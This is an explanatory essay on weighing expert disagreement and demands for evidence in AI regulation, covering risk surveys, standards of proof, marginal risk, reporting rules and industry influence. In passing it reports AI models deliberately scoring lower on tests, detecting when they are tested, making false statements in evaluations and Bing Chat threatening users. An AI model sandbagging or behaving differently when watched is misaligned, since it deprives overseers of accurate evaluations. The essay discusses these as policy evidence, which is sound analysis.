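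The institute's figures depend on how fast AI progresses. In an earlier survey of its panel, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. Suppose the risk in that middle case is somewhere between 2% and 10%. The overall risk is then between

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 3.8%

and

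0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 7.8%.

This range is rough because medians do not combine exactly and at least one reader thinks the panel's organisers misreported the answers about scenarios. It is close to the AI Impacts median, but the two groups were estimating different disasters.

Experts are more confident that AI will cause smaller disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The number of deaths is close to the threshold in California's SB 53, but the forecasters expected many such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure, and the law would not cover all of these. A legislator deciding on such a law should pay more attention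 to these answers than to those about extinction.

### Why 5% and 3.4% do not conflict

Karanam fairly concludes from the UCL survey that AI researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction. The article's title goes further and suggests that they are not concerned about it, which does not follow because the UCL figure is a share of people and the AI Impacts figure is a probability.

The AI Impacts result doesn't determine the UCL result, or vice versa. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry most about misinformation, which they see every day. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would find nobody who named extinction. Now suppose 97 of them put the chance at zero, and three put it at 90% and worry about nothing else. The median would be zero, but 3% would name extinction.

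The UCL answers on other subjects show the same thing. Only 4.5% of researchers named bias and 4.0% named privacy, but that doesn't mean the rest think AI systems are unbiased or that privacy is safe. Only 10.6% named malicious use, the most common worry.

The team counted 4.0% as worried about alignment and control, meaning whether people can keep advanced AI in line with human values and under human direction. The team could place one answer in several categories, so the share who named existential risk, control or both is between 4.0% and 7.4%.

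The UCL survey was larger than the AI Impacts survey but had a lower response rate, 4% compared with 15%. AI Impacts made this comparison and has an interest in the result, but a low response rate does increase the risk that the respondents were unrepresentative.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from an "existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions, and he doubted that most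 respondents were analysing the risk carefully.

Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted answering the survey because it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also suspected that funders who already worried about extinction had influenced the survey.

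Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts' later reply was mainly about who had taken part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. AI Impacts spent much of its funding on paying respondents, so that people without strong views would also answer.

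Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts also found a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the overall result was not due to worried researchers answering in large numbers.

This result doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, which was to the questions, not the respondents. It even supports him a little, because if people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, many of the answers were probably quick guesses.

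The extinction question in the table does not assume human-level machines, so his complaint about that assumption does not apply to it. But the wording of questions clearly affected the answers. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median for this version was 10%, twice the median for the question in the table. Respondents also gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the automation of all occupations an even chance until 2116.

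In a different survey, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the same form. The estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, as far as Grace knows, and that a person who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply is reasonable, but AI Impacts also accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and treats them as rough estimates.

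Grace notes that people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey's thousands of answers show that this is false, but they don't show that the true probability is near 5%.

The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The survey's median was at least 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is hard to guess whether it has changed since then, after much faster progress than many researchers expected.

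### Do doubters just not know the arguments?

One way to settle the disagreement would be to show that one side is uninformed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some evidence for this. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. It refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

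The respondents least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with such concepts. If they doubt the risk because they don't know the concepts, a campaigner could fairly say that informed experts agree about loss of control, and the grade in the table would have to change.

But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make it their career, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. Field's sample makes this explanation hard to rule out because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field also belonged. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a critic could dismiss them as uninformed too, with about as much justification.

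In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk gave estimates that were similar to or only somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, their estimates should have been much higher.

Kestin and Soares tested this more directly by surveying 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. At the event, Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. Beforehand, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates of the risk as those who did not. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

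So hearing the case for concern can change a newcomer's mind, as Field would expect. But the newcomers answered again right after the event and may have felt some pressure to agree. They could also have been persuaded without becoming well informed. Everyone there had chosen to go to an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so researchers who doubt the whole subject probably did not attend.

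These studies do not show that doubters are ignorant. Some doubters might worry more if they knew the arguments, but self-selection explains Field's finding at least as well. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of AI researchers, without arguing for a conclusion, and compare the two halves' views some months later.

In Field's other results, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A campaigner who quoted only the first figure, or a lobbyist who quoted only the second, would misdescribe a divided group.

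### Two errors to avoid

One error is to call an agreed claim disputed. Scientists agree that users can bypass safeguards, so a lobbyist who says they are still arguing about it is using contested-consensus framing. People often make this mistake by taking a real disagreement about one claim, such as the probability of extinction, and describing the whole subject as uncertain. A lobbyist would be right, however, to say that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

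The other error is to treat agreement on one claim as agreement on another. Experts agree that models have made false statements in tests and that people can get around safeguards. A campaigner makes this error by citing that agreement as proof that experts expect a catastrophe, which is disputed. Even experts who expect a catastrophe may disagree about whether a particular bill would prevent it.

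## Second step: test the demand for more evidence

A lobbyist who says that experts disagree about biological weapons or loss of control is right. If he adds that lawmakers should therefore wait for better evidence, he is recommending a policy, and a survey of experts can't show whether that policy is good. Three checks help to judge it: research, standard of proof and false alternative.

### The case for a high standard of proof

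During the dispute over California's SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that major legislation would do more harm than good if its writers did not clearly understand the risks. For example, American and European policies used computing thresholds to decide which models to cover, and Bommasani and colleagues knew of no solid evidence for the chosen thresholds.

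They did not ask for strong evidence before every rule. They thought transparency requirements would help people analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. In 2025, the same seventeen researchers and three others went further, urging policymakers to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry and others have used appeals to evidence to justify doing nothing.

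The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to one kind of evidence, estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. An insurer can base an estimate on past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can use thousands of smaller impacts to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.

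That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

A forecaster's track record does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, some of them a thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing reliably which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts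 under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, and that anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the estimates behind them. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to this forecast, so they cannot be confident of it either. The reader is right, but the argument about freedom does not depend on the forecast.

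Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. Their examples include transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wants regulators to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wrote that governments should depart from their existing rules for computer systems only once they understand this added risk. He thought people were still discussing it in hypotheticals at the time. A year earlier, in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado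 (2023) had told a US Senate forum that people often predicted the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". The firm has since included the idea of marginal risk in its proposals for federal law. According to a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, any new AI law should clearly define the marginal risks it addresses.

The basic idea is sound, because a chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe adds little danger if anyone can find that recipe with a search engine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defence against biological attacks is to control dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not the attacker uses AI.

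People use "marginal risk" in two ways. Bommasani and colleagues mean the amount of risk that AI adds compared with tools such as search engines. Casado means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI tripled the number of successful computer break-ins without making any new kind of break-in possible, the marginal risk would be large in the first sense, but there might be none in the second. Anyone who says that nobody has shown a marginal risk should explain which sense they mean.

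To measure the amount, researchers need a baseline, such as the internet-only group in an uplift study. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory task with a chatbot. Unless the company also tested people without one, it cannot tell how many of the 30 would have succeeded anyway. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still lack a systematic comparison of this kind. Casado is therefore right that the evidence is thin, but AI companies are well placed to collect more.

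The choice of baseline also matters. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets the company consider what rival models can do. If similar models with few safeguards are already available, the company can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

That is reasonable for a single release, but less so if every company does it repeatedly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk grows without anyone noticing because developers keep comparing new models with recent ones. If each release raised the risk by 10%, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1^10). Comparing every model with what people could do before chatbots existed would reveal the increase.

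### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues answer that the existing evidence is biased, so a policymaker who relies on it alone will overlook some dangers. The evidence is biased partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Some harms are also harder to study. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases are harder to detect. An unprecedented disaster provides no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

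Researchers' own interests may matter too. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any way the technology could do harm. But selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a well-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, and journalists don't pick their stories at random.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these can reduce the uncertainty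 by producing better evidence and usually cost much less.

They propose 15 goals for regulation that a government can pursue without first deciding which AI risks are real. The table groups the goals by purpose.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Basic facts about models | Register advanced models; document their intended behaviour and scale; document the computing resources behind them |
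| Assessing and reducing risk | Assess risks internally; have an independent party assess them; report plans to reduce them; document security measures; document shutdown procedures |
| Learning what happens in use | Monitor models after release; report serious incidents; label AI-generated content |
| Outside scrutiny | Make the documents available; let courts compare a company's documents with those of its peers; protect whistleblowers |

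Companies may not produce this evidence voluntarily, because opponents in a lawsuit can use a company's own documents against it. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies about engineers who report possible design flaws by email. A company that follows such advice will have fewer written records of danger, so legislators may wait a long time for them.

By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and partly met five as of February 2025. The United States had fully met only one, by setting up a government institute. American states have since filled some of the gaps. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

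Casper and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that the rules would be too burdensome, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what they require. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, and that a democratic society does not need protection from information.

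The second answer is convincing, but the first is a little hasty. Independent assessments can be slow and expensive, and smaller developers have made fewer promises. The two kinds of rule also overlap in practice, since a company that must complete an assessment before releasing a model cannot release it in the meantime. European regulators already have to decide how much testing to require, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for evaluations that yield meaningful information about risk without excessive burden.

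So it is fair to ask for evidence that a reporting rule would produce useful information at a reasonable cost, which is a much lower standard than proving the danger first. A rule that required companies to test against a baseline, for instance, would produce the evidence on marginal risk that Casado wants.

### What the tobacco and climate quotations show

Casper and colleagues took the older examples in their quotation exercise from tobacco and climate change, where the danger turned out to be real. Casado, by contrast, recalls that many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although companies have since run far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security threats. Someone who had asked for more evidence about GPT-2 would have sounded much like the cancer doctor in 1965, but would have been right. A fairer exercise would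 include false alarms as well as real dangers.

The quotations are easier to tell apart by date and subject than by wording. The cancer doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, when scientists had already reached a consensus, even by the later date Judge Kessler gave for it. Representative Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in 2024 about mass-casualty harms from advanced AI, which experts disagreed about then and still do. The doctor's claim therefore fails the expert standing check, while theirs largely passes it.

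Casper et al. and Hiscott both quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company. Green called the demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". He was in a position to know, but innocent people also ask for proof when accused, so the demand alone is weak evidence of guilt.

### Four questions about the missing evidence

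It is more useful to ask what evidence the speaker wants. Four questions cover most of what a legislator needs to know:

1. What result would change your mind?
2. Who could produce it?
3. By when?
4. Do you support the rules that would produce it?

The biologist at the hearing could easily answer that she would change her mind if novices with a chatbot did clearly better at a harmless laboratory procedure than novices without one. Her own laboratory could run the trial within a year if a company gave her access to its model, and she would welcome a rule requiring that access. The lobbyist could give the same first answer. But if he then said that only the companies had the data and that no law should make them share it, he would be asking for evidence while opposing the means of getting it.

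Someone may honestly answer "no" to the last question because a rule is badly drafted or would force companies to publish details that would help attackers. But they should then be able to suggest a better way to get the evidence.

The table shows how far the published arguments for a high standard of proof answer these questions.

| | What would change their minds | Who would produce it | By when | Evidence-seeking rules |
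|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Particular capabilities or harms, not yet specified | Universities, civil society, government and industry | No date | Supported, more firmly in 2025 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Well-grounded risk estimates, which they do not expect soon | Researchers, with government funding and monitoring | No date | Supported |
| Casado | A "reasonable understanding" of marginal risk | Not stated | No date | None proposed in his 2024 article |

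Bommasani and colleagues come closest to fully answering the first question. They suggest a blueprint, though they leave drafting it for later. It would match possible developments, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree beforehand on what to do if it happened.

Casper and colleagues call the other proposed milestones "unworkably vague". One was a taxonomy of AI risks, though a public database already classified such risks. People can repeat a demand indefinitely if nobody can tell whether it has been met, even when those who first made it were sincere.

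Casado says least in his article about what evidence would satisfy him. But the article is a short opinion piece, so a legislator should ask him the questions before concluding that no evidence would.

The second question leads to the research check, which Bommasani and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor pass easily because they study AI for a living. AI companies have the hardest check to pass, because they have the models, the money and the records of how people use them. Citing its own work is a rough sign that an organisation does original research. Tran and colleagues found that all types of commenter on federal AI proposals cited their own work, but that a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these citations. An organisation can also cite its own opinion papers, so a better test is whether it has run a study that could have contradicted its position.

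To check the standard of proof, a legislator should find out whether the speaker would accept any evidence short of an actual disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Each of these methods can mislead, but someone who rejects them all is asking for evidence that will exist only after the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

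### How a moving standard reveals itself

Suppose a company's spokesman says that AI models cannot find serious flaws in software. When a test shows that they can, he says that a test is not a real attack. After a real attack, he says that the damage was small. Each reply may be true and worth discussing, but his confidence never changes, and that is a sign of bad faith. An honest doubter who gets the result she asked for becomes at least a little less doubtful, even if she still wants another study.

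Noticing this requires a record of what the speaker asked for. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators specify the standard of evidence before testing begins, where feasible, and justify it by how severe an error would be and whether it could be reversed. A committee could apply the same idea to witnesses by writing down their answers to the four questions and reading them back at the next hearing.

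Written policies make such changes easier to see. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of AI developers' safety frameworks. One developer's threshold for models that speed up AI research at first covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, but the later version covers only one that "has been used" in this way. The later threshold requires more evidence, because a test can show that a model could be used this way but not that it has been. Another framework first called for discussing possible improvements every six months, and later at least every twelve.

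Neither change proves bad faith. The first developer may have found that it could not measure the ability reliably. But a company that makes such a change should announce it and give the reason.

Campaigners can also change the standard of evidence. Suppose a campaigner demands a test for some dangerous ability, and when the model doesn't show that ability, she says the model must have been hiding it. She may be right, since models have sometimes scored lower on purpose, but she should say what result would reassure her.

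### A break-even calculation

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about a rule. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion. If the chance without the rule is p, the rule prevents an average loss each year of

½ × p × $100 billion = p × $50 billion.

The rule breaks even when this equals its cost:

p = $100 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.2%.

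| Yearly chance without the rule | Average loss prevented per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $100 million | Loses $50 million |
| 0.2% | $100 million | $100 million | Breaks even |
| 1% | $500 million | $100 million | Gains $400 million |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose the rule, and someone who puts it at 1% should support it, so they can disagree without either having a hidden motive. A tenfold difference is modest compared with the range of forecasts in the 2022 tournament, although those forecasters were estimating the chance of a different disaster.

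Experience will not settle the question quickly. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1%, the probability of ten years without one is 0.999^10 ≈ 99%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the probability is 0.99^10 ≈ 90%. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should, after ten years without an accident, give the lower one only a 52% chance of being right.

People can also disagree about how well the rule works. If it prevented only a tenth of accidents, the yearly chance of an accident would have to be 1% for the rule to break even. A sceptic can therefore accept the higher estimate of the danger and still doubt that the rule is worth its cost.

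Now suppose that a reporting rule costs only $5 million a year and prevents a tenth of accidents because companies fix some of the problems they have to report. It breaks even at

$5 million ÷ (0.1 × $100 billion) = 0.05%.

Both people should support it.

The reporting rule can be worth having even if it prevents no accidents directly. Take a legislator who leans towards the sceptics. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. Her average estimate is

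0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%,

which is just below the break-even point, so she votes against the expensive rule. But if the reports revealed the true figure, there is a 10% chance that she would discover that the expensive rule gains $400 million a year. Before she sees the reports, that prospect is worth 0.1 × $400 million = $40 million for every year after they arrive. If the reports had only a one-in-four chance of revealing the answer, they would still be worth $10 million a year, twice their cost.

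Economists make a similar argument for waiting. In a comment to the US Office of Management and Budget, the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) describes real options analysis, which businesses use to decide whether to invest now or later. A firm that postpones building a factory can still build it next year, when it may know more about demand. A legislature that postpones a rule can also pass it later, and this option is most valuable if the rule would be hard to repeal. But waiting only helps if new information will arrive, and the legislator in the example who rejects both rules could wait ten years and learn almost nothing.

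The calculation treats a $100 billion disaster as a thousand times as bad as a $100 million cost, but many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster. The stated cost may also omit useful products that nobody develops because of the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because nobody knows the consequences of AI policies well, sometimes not even whether a policy would reduce or increase the danger. That is a good reason not to base the decision on the calculation alone, but it can still help two opponents find out whether they disagree about the danger, the cost or how well the rule would work.

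### Unproven danger and unproven safety

After writing that the marginal risks of AI were still hypothetical, Casado added that, on the contrary, "AI appears to be tremendously safe". He mentioned cars that drive more safely than humans and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Those are good things, but they aren't evidence about whether a chatbot helps someone break into a computer network.

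He also had some relevant evidence, such as the lack of any meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US election, but it supports a narrower claim than "tremendously safe". His picture of cyberattacks is out of date, since criminals and state-linked groups now use AI in real operations. His argument fails the false alternative check where he infers safety from a lack of proof of danger.

Campaigners can make the opposite mistake and treat a failure to prove safety as proof of danger. A campaigner does this by telling a committee that AI companies have admitted helping novices develop biological weapons, when the companies' tests only failed to rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards, but that doesn't make the other 97% dangerous, because many may have little potential for misuse. Even among the highest-performing tools,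 only 23% have high misuse potential.

Hiscott repeats the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. It is true when nobody has looked, but less so when someone has looked carefully. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and a test that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the test would have caught the ability 80% of the time, she should lower her estimate to

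(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If the test would have caught the ability only 20% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 44%. A model that can detect when it is being tested may make a good test as unreliable as a poor one. When a company says that its tests found nothing, she should ask how often those tests find a dangerous ability that researchers have deliberately put in a model.

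## Third step: examine who is speaking and how they act

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, looked for signs that people were using doubt about superintelligence as a political tool, and found few. The doubters ran no advertising campaigns, and much of the debate took place in academic journals. One critic who had printed a quotation comparing an opponent to Donald Trump later apologised for it.

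Baum thought this could change if advanced AI became profitable. Companies had generally organised doubt about a risk only when their profits were at stake, and in 2018 nobody knew how much money this kind of AI would make. He also expected such a campaign to work well. Many of the people who understood the technology best would be building it, as if tobacco growers had studied whether smoking causes cancer. Many computer scientists sincerely doubted the risk, so companies would not need to pay them to say so. Unlike cigarette makers, some of these companies also ran search engines or social networks.

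The profits Baum was watching for are now in sight. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures had already passed $100 billion for 2026 by September. AI companies and their investors also pay for large political campaigns, which mostly argue about the effects of regulation rather than the science. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that the campaigns' backers want one national framework instead of separate state laws because, they argue, 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. A company can make that argument while accepting everything researchers say about the danger.

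The venture capital firm a16z comes closest to what Baum had in mind. Casado, one of its partners, described the marginal risks of AI as still hypothetical. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have since given $25 million each to Leading the Future, the main political group opposing stricter rules, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). The donations show that the founders care a great deal about how lawmakers answer the question, but they don't show that Casado disbelieves his own argument. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that wants binding rules.

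Baum asked about motives, which the origin and conduct checks cover. The origin check is whether an argument's history or sponsors reveal another aim, and the conduct check is whether the speaker acts as the stated aim requires.

### Company money in research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked how many of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. They found enough information to tell for 149 of the professors, and 77 of those (52%) had. Depending on how many of the other 118 had also received one, the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

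When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, 84% of the professors with known histories had some tie to the companies. This standard is very loose, since a summer job from 15 years ago counts as much as a current grant.

Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 58% had received direct funding, the same share as among all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83). The companies may therefore have been funding AI research in general rather than courting their most likely critics.

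Abdalla and Abdalla think the companies' money affects academic research, because people who depend on a funder tend to ask questions the funder likes. They do not accuse the companies of trying to influence academics. They say they cannot prove that, because no lawsuit has released the kind of documents that exposed the tobacco industry.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter measure, counting only papers that acknowledged funding from a company. Among about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. The true figures are probably higher, because not every paper names its funders.

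In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' rules would require them to declare.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
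| Abdalla and Abdalla | Computer science professors who had ever received a company grant or award | 52% of those with known funding |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Computer science professors with any past financial tie to the companies | 84% of those with known histories |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers that acknowledged company funding | 9% in 2022 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media articles with an author who had a recent company tie | 49% |

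People will quote the second row to make AI research look corrupt, or the third to make it look independent. Both figures can be right. The second row includes a professor for the rest of her career if she won a single company grant long ago, while the third includes only the papers written on that grant.

Fewer than half of the social media articles with company ties disclosed them. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Industrial selection could produce that pattern if companies funded scientists who already preferred to study users. But the data show only an association, and the scientists may have chosen their subjects before they had company ties.

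A search that finds no tie is weak evidence of independence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the CVs of journal editors with public records and found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Researchers often can't avoid dealing with the companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the industry facing possible regulation also controls the data scientists need to study its products. A legislator who ignored everyone with a company tie would ignore many of the people who have seen those data. It makes more sense to ask who chose the research question and whether anyone without a tie has reached the same result.

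### Undisclosed affiliations

Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 article, which called for a high standard of evidence before major AI legislation, listed its seventeen authors by their universities. Casper and colleagues found that five of them also had positions at companies that AI rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the writers disclosed in a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the companies. They also wrote that the article reflected only their personal views.

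Casper and colleagues are right to call this a failure of disclosure. A policymaker might well read a call for caution about regulation differently if she knew that a Meta executive had signed it. Casper and colleagues were able to find the affiliations, but few readers of a policy article will look up seventeen people.

The omission is weak evidence about whether the article is right. Twelve of the seventeen were not on Casper and colleagues' list. In 2025 the same group supported mandatory disclosure for large AI companies, an unlikely position if its aim were to protect them. Their complaint about computing thresholds is also true or false regardless of who made it.

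Companies use the same argument against their critics. Google once questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a competitor, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that Google thereby accepted that a funder's interests can distort research. It was fair of Google to mention the funding, but the funding alone did not show that the research was wrong.

### Influence on governments

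In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map how AI companies influence the rules that apply to them. The team, which included researchers from Trinity College Dublin and the University of Edinburgh, listed 27 methods, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. They found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles, with at least one in all but 11 of the articles.

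The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection of stories, chosen because they were about this kind of influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three global AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

The total also depends on judgement. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same methods for 21 of the 100 articles and had no method in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a normal procedure, but another team could easily have reached a very different total. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much companies influence regulation.

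The University of Edinburgh says in its announcement, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The similarity is partly a result of the study's method, because the team drew on earlier research about those industries when it made its list of techniques.

The arguments that companies and officials used are more informative than the total for anyone looking for manufactured doubt. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape came second, in 15. Both deserve scrutiny, but neither is a claim that the science is unsettled, which is the kind of claim the first two checks were designed for.

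Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than others in their comments to US regulators. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations, after leaving out more than 10,000 very short comments.

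Tran and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. They may be right about some companies, but their data cannot show it. They did not report whether the businesses that demanded evidence were the ones that cited little, and they did not examine what the citations were for. A company that explains what a rule would cost it may have nothing to cite.

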